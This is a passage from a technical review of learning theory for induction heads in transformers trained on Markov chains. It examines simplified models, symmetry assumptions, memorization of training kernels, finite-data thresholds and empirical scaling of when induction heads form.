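None of these joint-training results includes an out-of-distribution theorem. Muşat and colleagues prove confinement and emergence times, while Musat and colleagues prove invariance and compare gradients. The symmetry behind both papers is still a reason to expect some transfer to new tokens. Han and Ghoshdastidar's theorem covers strings of every length, but it applies to staged training, and the training distribution already includes every length.

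A joint-training proof for Nichani and colleagues' model would have to show that the first layer still converges to the parents while the second layer sharpens, and that the sharpness grows with the sequence length. The existing error calculation for new kernels would then apply unchanged. A proof for Chen and colleagues' model would also have to determine the final share of each set of lags, because their joint training run ended with a mixture of sets.

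## How much of a standard transformer do the proofs analyse?

The convergence proofs leave out most of a standard transformer's weights or fix them before training starts. Some of these choices only shorten the calculations, but the results for new data depend on the choices that rule out wrong solutions in advance or make the model treat all symbols alike.

### From 5,700 weights to 500

Nichani and colleagues start from a disentangled transformer, which appends each layer's output to its input instead of adding it, so the vectors grow with depth. With S = 10 symbols and T = 20 positions, the vector at each position starts with 30 entries, 10 for the token and 20 for the position. The first layer doubles this to 60 and the second doubles it again to 120.

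This change costs nothing in expressive power. Nichani and colleagues prove that for every attention-only transformer, there is a disentangled one with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence. Their proof builds a matrix Z that converts the long vector h̃ into the ordinary vector, h = Zh̃. At first, Z is just the token and position embeddings side by side. Each layer then extends Z with a copy of itself multiplied by the layer's value matrix. The ordinary attention score between two positions is hᵀQKᵀh′, where Q and K are the query and key matrices. Substituting for h and h′ gives

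h̃ᵀ (ZᵀQKᵀZ) h̃′

so a disentangled layer with the single attention matrix ZᵀQKᵀZ computes the same scores. The converse also holds if the ordinary transformer is wide enough, which here means 120 entries.

The equivalence concerns what the two architectures can compute. It doesn't show that they learn the same function in training, and it doesn't cover feed-forward layers or layer normalization. It no longer applies once the reduced model holds everything fixed except two blocks.

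| Trainable weights, S = 10 and T = 20 | Full disentangled model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 30 × 30 = 900 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| Second attention layer | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Output layer | 10 × 120 = 1,200 | 0 |
| Total | 5,700 | 500 |

Only 310 of the 500 can affect the output. The other 190 are among the 400 position scores and have no effect, because no position can attend to a later one.

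In the full model, the second layer has weights that compare positions with positions, and these could store a positional shortcut. Another 100 weights in the output layer act directly on the last token and could store a table of each symbol's usual successors. Either solution could fail on new data. The reduced model sets all of these weights to zero, so the out-of-distribution theorem depends partly on this restriction, and its proof doesn't have to show that training avoids such solutions.

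### Restrictions that mostly simplify the algebra

Chen and colleagues mask the first M positions in the second layer's attention, because those positions don't have M earlier tokens to copy from. They say the mask only simplifies the analysis, and they leave it out of their experiments. With M = 3 and 100 tokens, it affects 3% of the positions. The theorems are about long sequences, but the mask would matter on very short ones. In the opening six-token example, a one-position mask would remove the false match at position 1.

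Merging the query and key matrices into one is also mostly harmless, though it changes how fast the model learns. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query weight q and a key weight k, and the loss pushes the score up with strength G. A merged weight grows at rate G, but the product of separate weights grows at rate (q² + k²)G. If q and k are both 0.01, the product grows 5,000 times slower than the merged weight. If they are both 2, it grows eight times as fast.

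*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) derives this kind of rescaling for a one-layer transformer. It also reports that attention becomes sharper when the query and key weights learn faster than the output weights, even if the predictions are about equally good. So merging could change how sharp the attention is when training stops, and therefore the size of the error on new data, but it doesn't change the effect of a given set of final attention scores.

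Some evidence suggests that both versions learn similar solutions when data are plentiful, as they are under the population loss. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared them in a model with linear attention. With ample data, both learned a similar diagonal structure, which is the optimal solution. Neither learned it when data were scarce, and the version with separate weights had the lower generalization error.

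The starting condition on the copying heads is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues start each head close to its own lag. The heads must differ somewhat at the start, because identical heads get identical gradients and stay identical. But the difference can be far smaller than the theorem requires. In their experiments with several parents per token, Nichani and colleagues used random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each head still learned a different parent. The condition also doesn't reveal which lags are parents, since every lag in the window gets a head. It helps training reach the circuit but doesn't affect how the finished circuit handles a new kernel.

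### Restrictions that help produce the guarantee

In both papers, the second attention layer averages one-hot tokens, and that average is the model's prediction. A standard transformer multiplies the average by learned matrices and applies another softmax, and these extra steps make it harder for the model to predict accurately on every kernel.

Suppose there are two symbols and the attention layer has counted perfectly, so its average is (p, 1 − p), the true probabilities. If the output layer multiplies this by a learned scale c before the softmax, the prediction for the first symbol is

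1 / (1 + e^(−c(2p − 1)))

The reduced models skip the last softmax, so accurate counts become accurate probabilities for any kernel. The error bound for unseen kernels relies on this. With the softmax, a scale of c = 2.75 gives the right prediction when the true probability is p = 0.9, but it gives 0.75 when p = 0.70 and 0.94 when p = 0.99. These figures are calculated from the softmax formula, not taken from a published result. More context doesn't help, because the figures already assume perfect counts. A feed-forward layer after the attention could correct the distortion, but it would have to learn the correction from the training kernels.

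Fixing the output to copy tokens matters even more for unseen symbols. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* studies a task in which the model must output the symbol it is given. Training might use A, B and C, and the test might use D. For very wide embeddings, the paper proves that the loss on unseen symbols doesn't fall early in training. Adding a trainable multiple of the identity to the value and output map solves this, because the model can learn one number from A, B and C that also applies to D. The convergence proofs start with that identity map already in place.

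Lazić and colleagues found that such a change isn't enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols, because their output vectors collapse together during training. They got reliable results on logic problems by combining dedicated copying heads with a wide variety of symbols in training, and by either freezing the embeddings or resetting them periodically. The convergence proofs also exclude this second problem by assumption, because they use one-hot embeddings, which are frozen and perfectly distinct.

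The polynomial feed-forward layer of Chen and colleagues shares coefficients across features in a similar way. With ten symbols, three copying heads and sets of at most two lags, the layer has 1 + 30 + 300 = 331 features but only seven coefficients. One coefficient covers all 100 pairs of symbols at lags 1 and 2. If training raises it because of common pairs, the model also becomes better at matching pairs it has never seen. An ordinary feed-forward layer doesn't share coefficients between pairs in this way, so it could learn to match only the familiar ones. Chen and colleagues note that a wide enough ordinary layer can represent the polynomial features, but leave open whether training would produce them.

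### What symmetry does, and when it fails

The second layer of Nichani and colleagues' reduced model has 100 weights for ten symbols, so it could in principle learn to match some symbols and not others. The symmetry of the prior prevents this. If relabelling the symbols leaves the prior unchanged, then swapping A and B throughout the data must leave the expected gradient unchanged under the same swap. This holds for every pair of symbols, so all the diagonal entries of the gradient are equal, and so are all the off-diagonal ones. The starting matrix, β₀I, has this form too, and so the trained matrix must be

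A⁽²⁾ = βI + cJ

where J is a matrix of ones, which has no effect after the softmax. Whatever the model learns about matching A with A therefore applies equally to the other nine symbols.

Besides a symmetric prior, the argument needs every symbol to be equally likely to come last in training. Each symbol has its own list of scores in A⁽²⁾, which the model uses only when that symbol comes last, and the gradient changes a list only on sequences that end in its symbol. Drawing the last token uniformly meets this requirement.

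Suppose there are three symbols, A, B and C, and the prior is symmetric, but every training sequence ends in A or B. C still occurs inside the sequences. The first layer learns the parents as before, because by symmetry A and B alone give the same ranking of positions. But C's list of scores stays at its starting value. The table shows the result for a long test sequence in which A leads to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8, and every other transition has probability 0.1. After training, β is 5 for A and B but still 0.01 for C. The scores leave out the constant that cancels.

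| Last token | Score for a copied A, B, C | Predicted probability of A, B, C | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.79, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| B | 0, 5, 0 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.79 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |

After C, the model can only give the overall frequencies, and it loses 0.46 nats at any sequence length. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because it never includes a prediction after C. The model would fail in the same way if the last symbol were a fourth one that never occurred in training.

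Chen and colleagues' model would pass this test even without a symmetric prior, because none of its parameters is specific to one symbol. Its architecture guarantees equal treatment of the symbols before training begins, as the data does in the other paper.

Natural text has much less symmetry. Musat and colleagues, whose model keeps separate query, key, value and output weights, consider data in which some tokens have fixed partners. If "salt" usually goes with "pepper", swapping "salt" with "Tuesday" changes the data, so only relabellings that keep partners together count as symmetries. The attention weights can then contain a second component that matches each token with its partner instead of with itself. Musat and colleagues argue that a model that depends only on relations between tokens is the kind that generalizes to unseen tokens. Real vocabularies also have very uneven frequencies,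 so some tokens are in nearly the same position as C.

### Do fuller models learn the same weights?

The best argument for the reduced models is that larger ones seem to become similar to them in training. Nichani and colleagues trained all 5,700 weights of a larger model on a Markov chain, on question-and-answer pairs and on a random graph, and in each case the first layer learned the graph. These runs started with every weight at zero, so they didn't need the small initial tendency to match that the theorem assumes. In a further test on 20 random graphs with three symbols, positions with a parent gave that parent 84% of their first-layer attention on average, a clear preference but well short of the near-total concentration in the theorem.

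Nichani and colleagues also trained a standard two-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer between the attention layers, and its first-layer attention again resembled the graph. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the token and position embeddings were fixed random vectors, so the model couldn't develop the collapse that Lazić and colleagues describe. The plotted attention is also an average over 1,024 sequences, so it may not show copying that varies with the tokens in each sequence.

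In the joint training run by Chen and colleagues, the restored query and key matrices and the value matrix all started at 0.001 times the identity. The query and key matrices ended near zero, and the value matrix ended near a multiple of the identity. The gradient on the query matrix is proportional to the key matrix and vice versa, so when both are this small they would move very slowly even if the data favoured copying based on content. The value matrix grew from 0.001 to about 0.07 on the diagonal, but it was diagonal to begin with. The run suggests that training stays near the simplified model when it starts nearby. A run with larger, random starting matrices would better test whether training approaches that model from farther away.

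A more basic limit is that these comparisons examine weights learned from the training distribution. Weights that the training data never use get no gradient, so they can stay small without being correct, like C's scores in the three-symbol example. A weight that barely affects the training loss might also matter a lot on other data. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would measure a fully trained model's error on kernels outside its prior. Lepage and colleagues did run such a test, and the error rose, though not necessarily because the counting failed.

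### Induction heads that don't stay put

Language models have many heads that could perform the same function, and nothing assigns that function to one of them. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, across training checkpoints. Each test sequence was made of random tokens, with a pair A B inserted and a second A at the end. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention from the final A to the induction target was at least 50 times a uniform baseline.

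Such heads appeared early, after about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and at most 20 billion in OLMoE. Training then continued for hundreds of billions of tokens in Pythia and trillions in the other two. In each model, of all the heads in the first or final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. OLMo only gained heads, but Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong ones. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

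Xu disabled the lost heads to find out whether they still mattered. In Pythia, disabling them reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed. By the end of training, they had switched to attending to the first token of the sequence, and disabling them did not reduce accuracy. In OLMoE, one of the two strongest early heads had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token. It still contributed to induction, because finding that occurrence is part of the same computation, and disabling it reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points.

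This turnover of heads cannot happen in the reduced models. Nichani and colleagues' model has one head per layer, and during the first stage its attention to the parents only increases. In a language model, a guarantee based on the learned weights would have to cover a changing group of heads or apply only after the group settles. Xu had only one training run per model, and which heads were lost or gained probably depends on the run, but some turnover occurred in all three models.

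The models also did poorly on the test sequences. At the end of training they ranked B first only about 4–5% of the time, even though they had heads with the right attention pattern. An ideal induction head would almost always be right. Random tokens are very unlike natural text, so this is a rough test of out-of-distribution behaviour.

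## What changes when the training data are finite?

The population loss is an average over unlimited kernels from the prior and unlimited sequences from each kernel. Training on too few sequences makes the gradients noisy, which more sequences from the same kernels would fix. More sequences don't help when there are too few kernels, because the model can memorize the kernels and recall them instead of estimating anything. The number of kernels matters more for an out-of-distribution claim, because with K training kernels the prior is a list of K kernels, and any other kernel is out of distribution.

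### Two kernels in training, a third at test

Take the earlier two-symbol prior with two equally likely training chains, one that repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.9. The best predictor for these data works out which chain produced the sequence and then uses that chain's stored probabilities:

prediction(s′) = Σₖ P(chain k | sequence so far) · πₖ(s′ | last token)

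Each repeat multiplies the odds in favour of the repeating chain by 9, and each switch divides them by 9. After ten transitions, this predictor's excess loss is below 0.001 nats per token. A counting induction head has to estimate two probabilities from the sequence, so its excess loss is roughly 1/L nats after L tokens, or 0.01 at 100 tokens. Recall therefore has lower loss than counting on the training data at any length, although the margin shrinks as the sequence grows.

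At test time, the chain repeats with probability 0.6. Repeats still outnumber switches, so with enough context the recall predictor settles on the 0.9 chain and loses 0.31 nats per token. With no transitions in context, it predicts 50/50 and loses only 0.02 nats, so the context makes its predictions much worse. The counting head loses about 0.01 nats at 100 tokens and keeps improving with more context.

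Yet the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues, trained on just these two chains, has a guarantee for the 0.6 chain on long enough sequences. So the theorem doesn't strictly need many kernels, but it does need a prior that is exactly symmetric and averages to uniform, and a model that, unlike an ordinary transformer, can't memorize.

### Transformers trained on a fixed list of chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains over ten symbols. They drew each row of each chain's transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. They generated new 512-token sequences at every training step, so only the number of chains was limited and the supply of sequences was practically unlimited.

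Four methods accounted for nearly all of the models' predictions:

| | Uses token frequencies | Uses adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls training kernels | Weights the stored kernels by how well their long-run frequencies fit | Weights the stored kernels by how well their transitions fit |
| Estimates from the sequence | Outputs the overall frequencies | Counts what followed the current token, as an induction head does |

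To tell the methods apart, Park and colleagues shuffled the context, which harms only the methods that use pairs. They also checked whether the predictions on a new chain were closer to the training kernels than to a fresh set of random kernels.

After 839 training steps, models trained on few chains did well on those chains and badly on new ones. The error on new chains fell sharply at 64 training chains, and beyond that it was almost the same as the error on the training chains. With 128 chains, the induction head appeared at around 600 steps and the error fell on both training and new chains. As training continued, the error on the training chains kept falling, but the error on new chains rose again because the model was moving from counting to recall. With 2,048 chains, the error on new chains did not rise again within the roughly 108,000 steps of training.

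A further test used a context far outside the prior, the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2. The guarantee for unseen kernels excludes this pattern because it is deterministic, but the model still continued it with 100% accuracy while counting dominated. After recall took over, the model followed the most similar training chain instead, and accuracy fell to one third. This is only one pattern, but it shows that a model can have the right circuit and then lose it while training on the same objective.

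Training strongly favours recall in this setting. By the usual large-sample approximation, a counting head loses about 0.09 nats per token when it estimates a ten-symbol kernel from 512 tokens, whereas a model that uses recall can identify the chain within a few dozen tokens and then loses almost nothing. On new chains, counting does better than recall. Using one randomly drawn kernel to predict a chain generated by another loses 0.90 nats per token on average, while a uniform guess loses only 0.37. Recall uses the closest training kernel rather than a random one, but Park and colleagues found that with many symbols even the closest kernel gave worse predictions than the average of all the training kernels.

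With only two symbols, counting almost never replaced recall, even with 2,048 training chains. This probably does little harm on new kernels. A two-symbol kernel is two numbers, and 2,048 random pairs cover the possibilities so densely that the nearest one to a new kernel is typically about 0.01 away, so recall should be nearly right there too.

### Does enough variety prevent memorization for good?

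*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reproduces these results in a similar setup and finds two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, the model never develops an induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000, it develops one but replaces it with recall if training lasts long enough. Above about 7,000, it should keep the induction head indefinitely.

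The lower threshold depends on which develops faster, the induction head or the circuit that memorizes the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer as their number grows. The circuit that develops faster comes to determine the prediction, which weakens the gradient that would build the other. Two interventions support this account. Slowing the induction circuit's learning, without changing what the network can compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the current chain sped up memorization and raised the threshold tenfold. At 94 chains the result depended on the random seed, and some runs still had no induction head after 50,000 steps.

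The memorizing circuit needs parts that the convergence proofs leave out. A feed-forward layer turns each adjacent pair of tokens into a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and another feed-forward layer combines the average with the current token to make a prediction. When the researchers replaced one sequence's average with that of a sequence from another chain, the model predicted according to the other chain's kernel. The reduced model of Nichani and colleagues and the model of Chen and colleagues have nothing after the second attention layer that could decode such an average.

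The same circuit can also generalize. When it was trained on many kernels and its average had at least as many dimensions as the kernel has entries, its predictions on new kernels were close to the best possible. Good predictions on new kernels therefore don't prove that a model has an induction head.

Whether the upper threshold is a real ceiling is less clear. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how quickly the time to memorization grew, and the shrinking share of chains that the model memorized gave an estimate nearer 5,000. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a gradual process instead. They model the log odds that a network memorizes rather than generalizes as

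c · t^(1−α) · (loss advantage of memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

where t is the amount of training and c and α are fitted constants. A fitted exponent also sets how heavily complexity counts. Early on, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The loss advantage eventually overtakes it. With more tasks, the switch comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Even with many tasks, their models drifted slowly towards memorizing.

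With only three fitted constants, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions, but the tasks were urns of coloured balls, linear regression and classification rather than Markov chains. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem. Wurgaft and colleagues allow the delay to become infinite when memorizing and generalizing give nearly the same predictions, and a network of fixed size can't store an unlimited list. In their experiments and those of Park and colleagues, wider networks memorized more, so enough kernels to keep one model from memorizing may be too few for a larger one.

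### How many sequences does the copying layer need?

The number of training sequences can also determine whether a circuit forms. A population analysis can't show this because it doesn't include that number. For the abrupt switch from averaging to copying in a single softmax layer, Lavie and colleagues predict a threshold of order L·ln²L training sequences, where L is the sequence length. Increasing L from 25 to 50 tokens would nearly triple this threshold. For linear attention, they predict a threshold of order L^(3/2)·V^(1/2), where V is the number of symbols.

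In this theory, the data have to outweigh a preference for small weights, which acts as weight decay. With softmax attention, the loss cannot be used to predict the switch before it happens.

The predictions hold up fairly well. In networks trained on 25-token sequences over five symbols, the softmax switch occurs at about 300 sequences. The paper's closed-form approximation gives about 250 if the softmax runs used equal weight scales and the same noise level as the linear runs. For linear attention, the theory predicts that copying starts at 322, so the advantage of softmax is barely visible at this size. It should grow with sequence length, because √(LV) eventually outpaces ln²L. The agreement is looser for an earlier transition in linear attention, when the layer begins to average over the context. The theory predicts this transition at 23 sequences, but the paper reports it at roughly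 100 in the trained networks.

Even this theory only partly accounts for finite data. It replaces the likelihood of the actual sample with that of the whole distribution, so the sample size determines how much weight the data get, but the peculiarities of a particular sample have no effect. The theory also doesn't cover training on too few kernels, because its task has no kernels. The tokens are independent and the target is always the previous token.

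### Batch size and context size

In language models, the timing depends on how much data each update uses. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula for the number of updates before induction heads appear:

updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context size in tokens. The formula gives:

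| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

Training with larger batches takes fewer updates but more data in total. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the configurations with two more random seeds gave similar timings.

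A proof that uses the population loss corresponds to training with an infinite batch. The fitted formula can't hold in that limit, because it would predict that induction heads appear after zero updates. At some batch size, the gradient must become accurate enough that adding sequences no longer helps, and the number of updates needed should then level off.

The effect of context size is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the formula, a context eight times as long cuts the number of updates by a factor of 3.6, but in the theories, longer contexts increase formation time. It grows with the square of the number of pairs in Muşat and colleagues' analysis and in proportion to length in Wang and colleagues'. The analysis in *Distinct mechanisms* gives N/log N for sequences of N tokens, or about 2N/(log N)² when the model predicts every token.

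Gradient noise could explain the difference. In the theories, a longer sequence dilutes the signal, but the gradient is exact. In real training, a longer context also puts more tokens in each update, which makes the gradient less noisy, and Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier appearance of induction heads to this. Longer contexts in natural text also contain more repeated word pairs, but when the team varied only the share of training passages with repeated pairs, the heads strengthened faster without appearing significantly earlier. The optimizer may also matter, since *Distinct mechanisms* confirms its scaling law for plain gradient methods and notes that more sophisticated optimizers depart from it.

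### What would a finite-kernel guarantee have to bound?

The result of Kawata and colleagues has a finite-sample version, unlike the two main convergence theorems for Markov chains. However, its task has no kernel to memorize.

For the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues, the natural finite-kernel version would replace the average over the prior with an average over K sampled kernels. The last step of the proof, from trained weights to the error on a new kernel, would not change, but the two training stages would need new bounds.

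In the first stage, the parent must still get the strongest gradient signal. For two symbols, only the position itself can get a stronger one, and this happens when the sampled kernels favour repeats. If the rows of each kernel are drawn uniformly, a short calculation gives a failure rate of one half for a single kernel, about a quarter for four kernels, 2–3% for 25 and almost zero for 100. For more symbols, a standard concentration bound suggests that K of order (S⁴/γ⁶)·log T kernels is enough, where S is the number of symbols and γ sets the lower limit on transition probabilities. This is millions of kernels for S = 10 and γ = 0.5, although the two-symbol case suggests that far fewer would be enough.

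The second stage looks harder because, with a finite sample, relabelling the symbols no longer leaves the training data unchanged, so the matrix that compares symbols can drift away from a multiple of the identity. It might match some symbols more sharply than others, or treat two symbols as similar because their successors happened to be similar in the sampled kernels. A proof would have to show that this drift stays small while the sharpness grows to order log T.

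Related results outside the induction-head setting bound the number of training tasks needed. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that a one-layer model with linear attention needs only a small number of tasks to get close to the best possible error on unseen ones. This is encouraging for the reduced model, which also has little capacity to memorize. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) gives more general bounds for models trained on a finite number of tasks, but they mainly bound the average error. The paper leaves open how to bound the error on an individual task, which a guarantee for each new kernel requires.

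*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that locates a new task among stored reference tasks and combines their predictions. In the paper's error bound, the number of training tasks needed depends on the dimension of the task space. A ten-symbol kernel has 90 free parameters, so covering the space would probably take an impractical number of kernels. An induction head doesn't require this coverage because it doesn't interpolate between stored kernels.

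A guarantee for a transformer with feed-forward layers would also have to account for the model recalling kernels it memorized in training. Training longer doesn't solve this, because between the two thresholds the model learns the induction head and then stops using it. The theorem would have to assume either more training kernels than the network can usefully memorize or an upper limit on training time.
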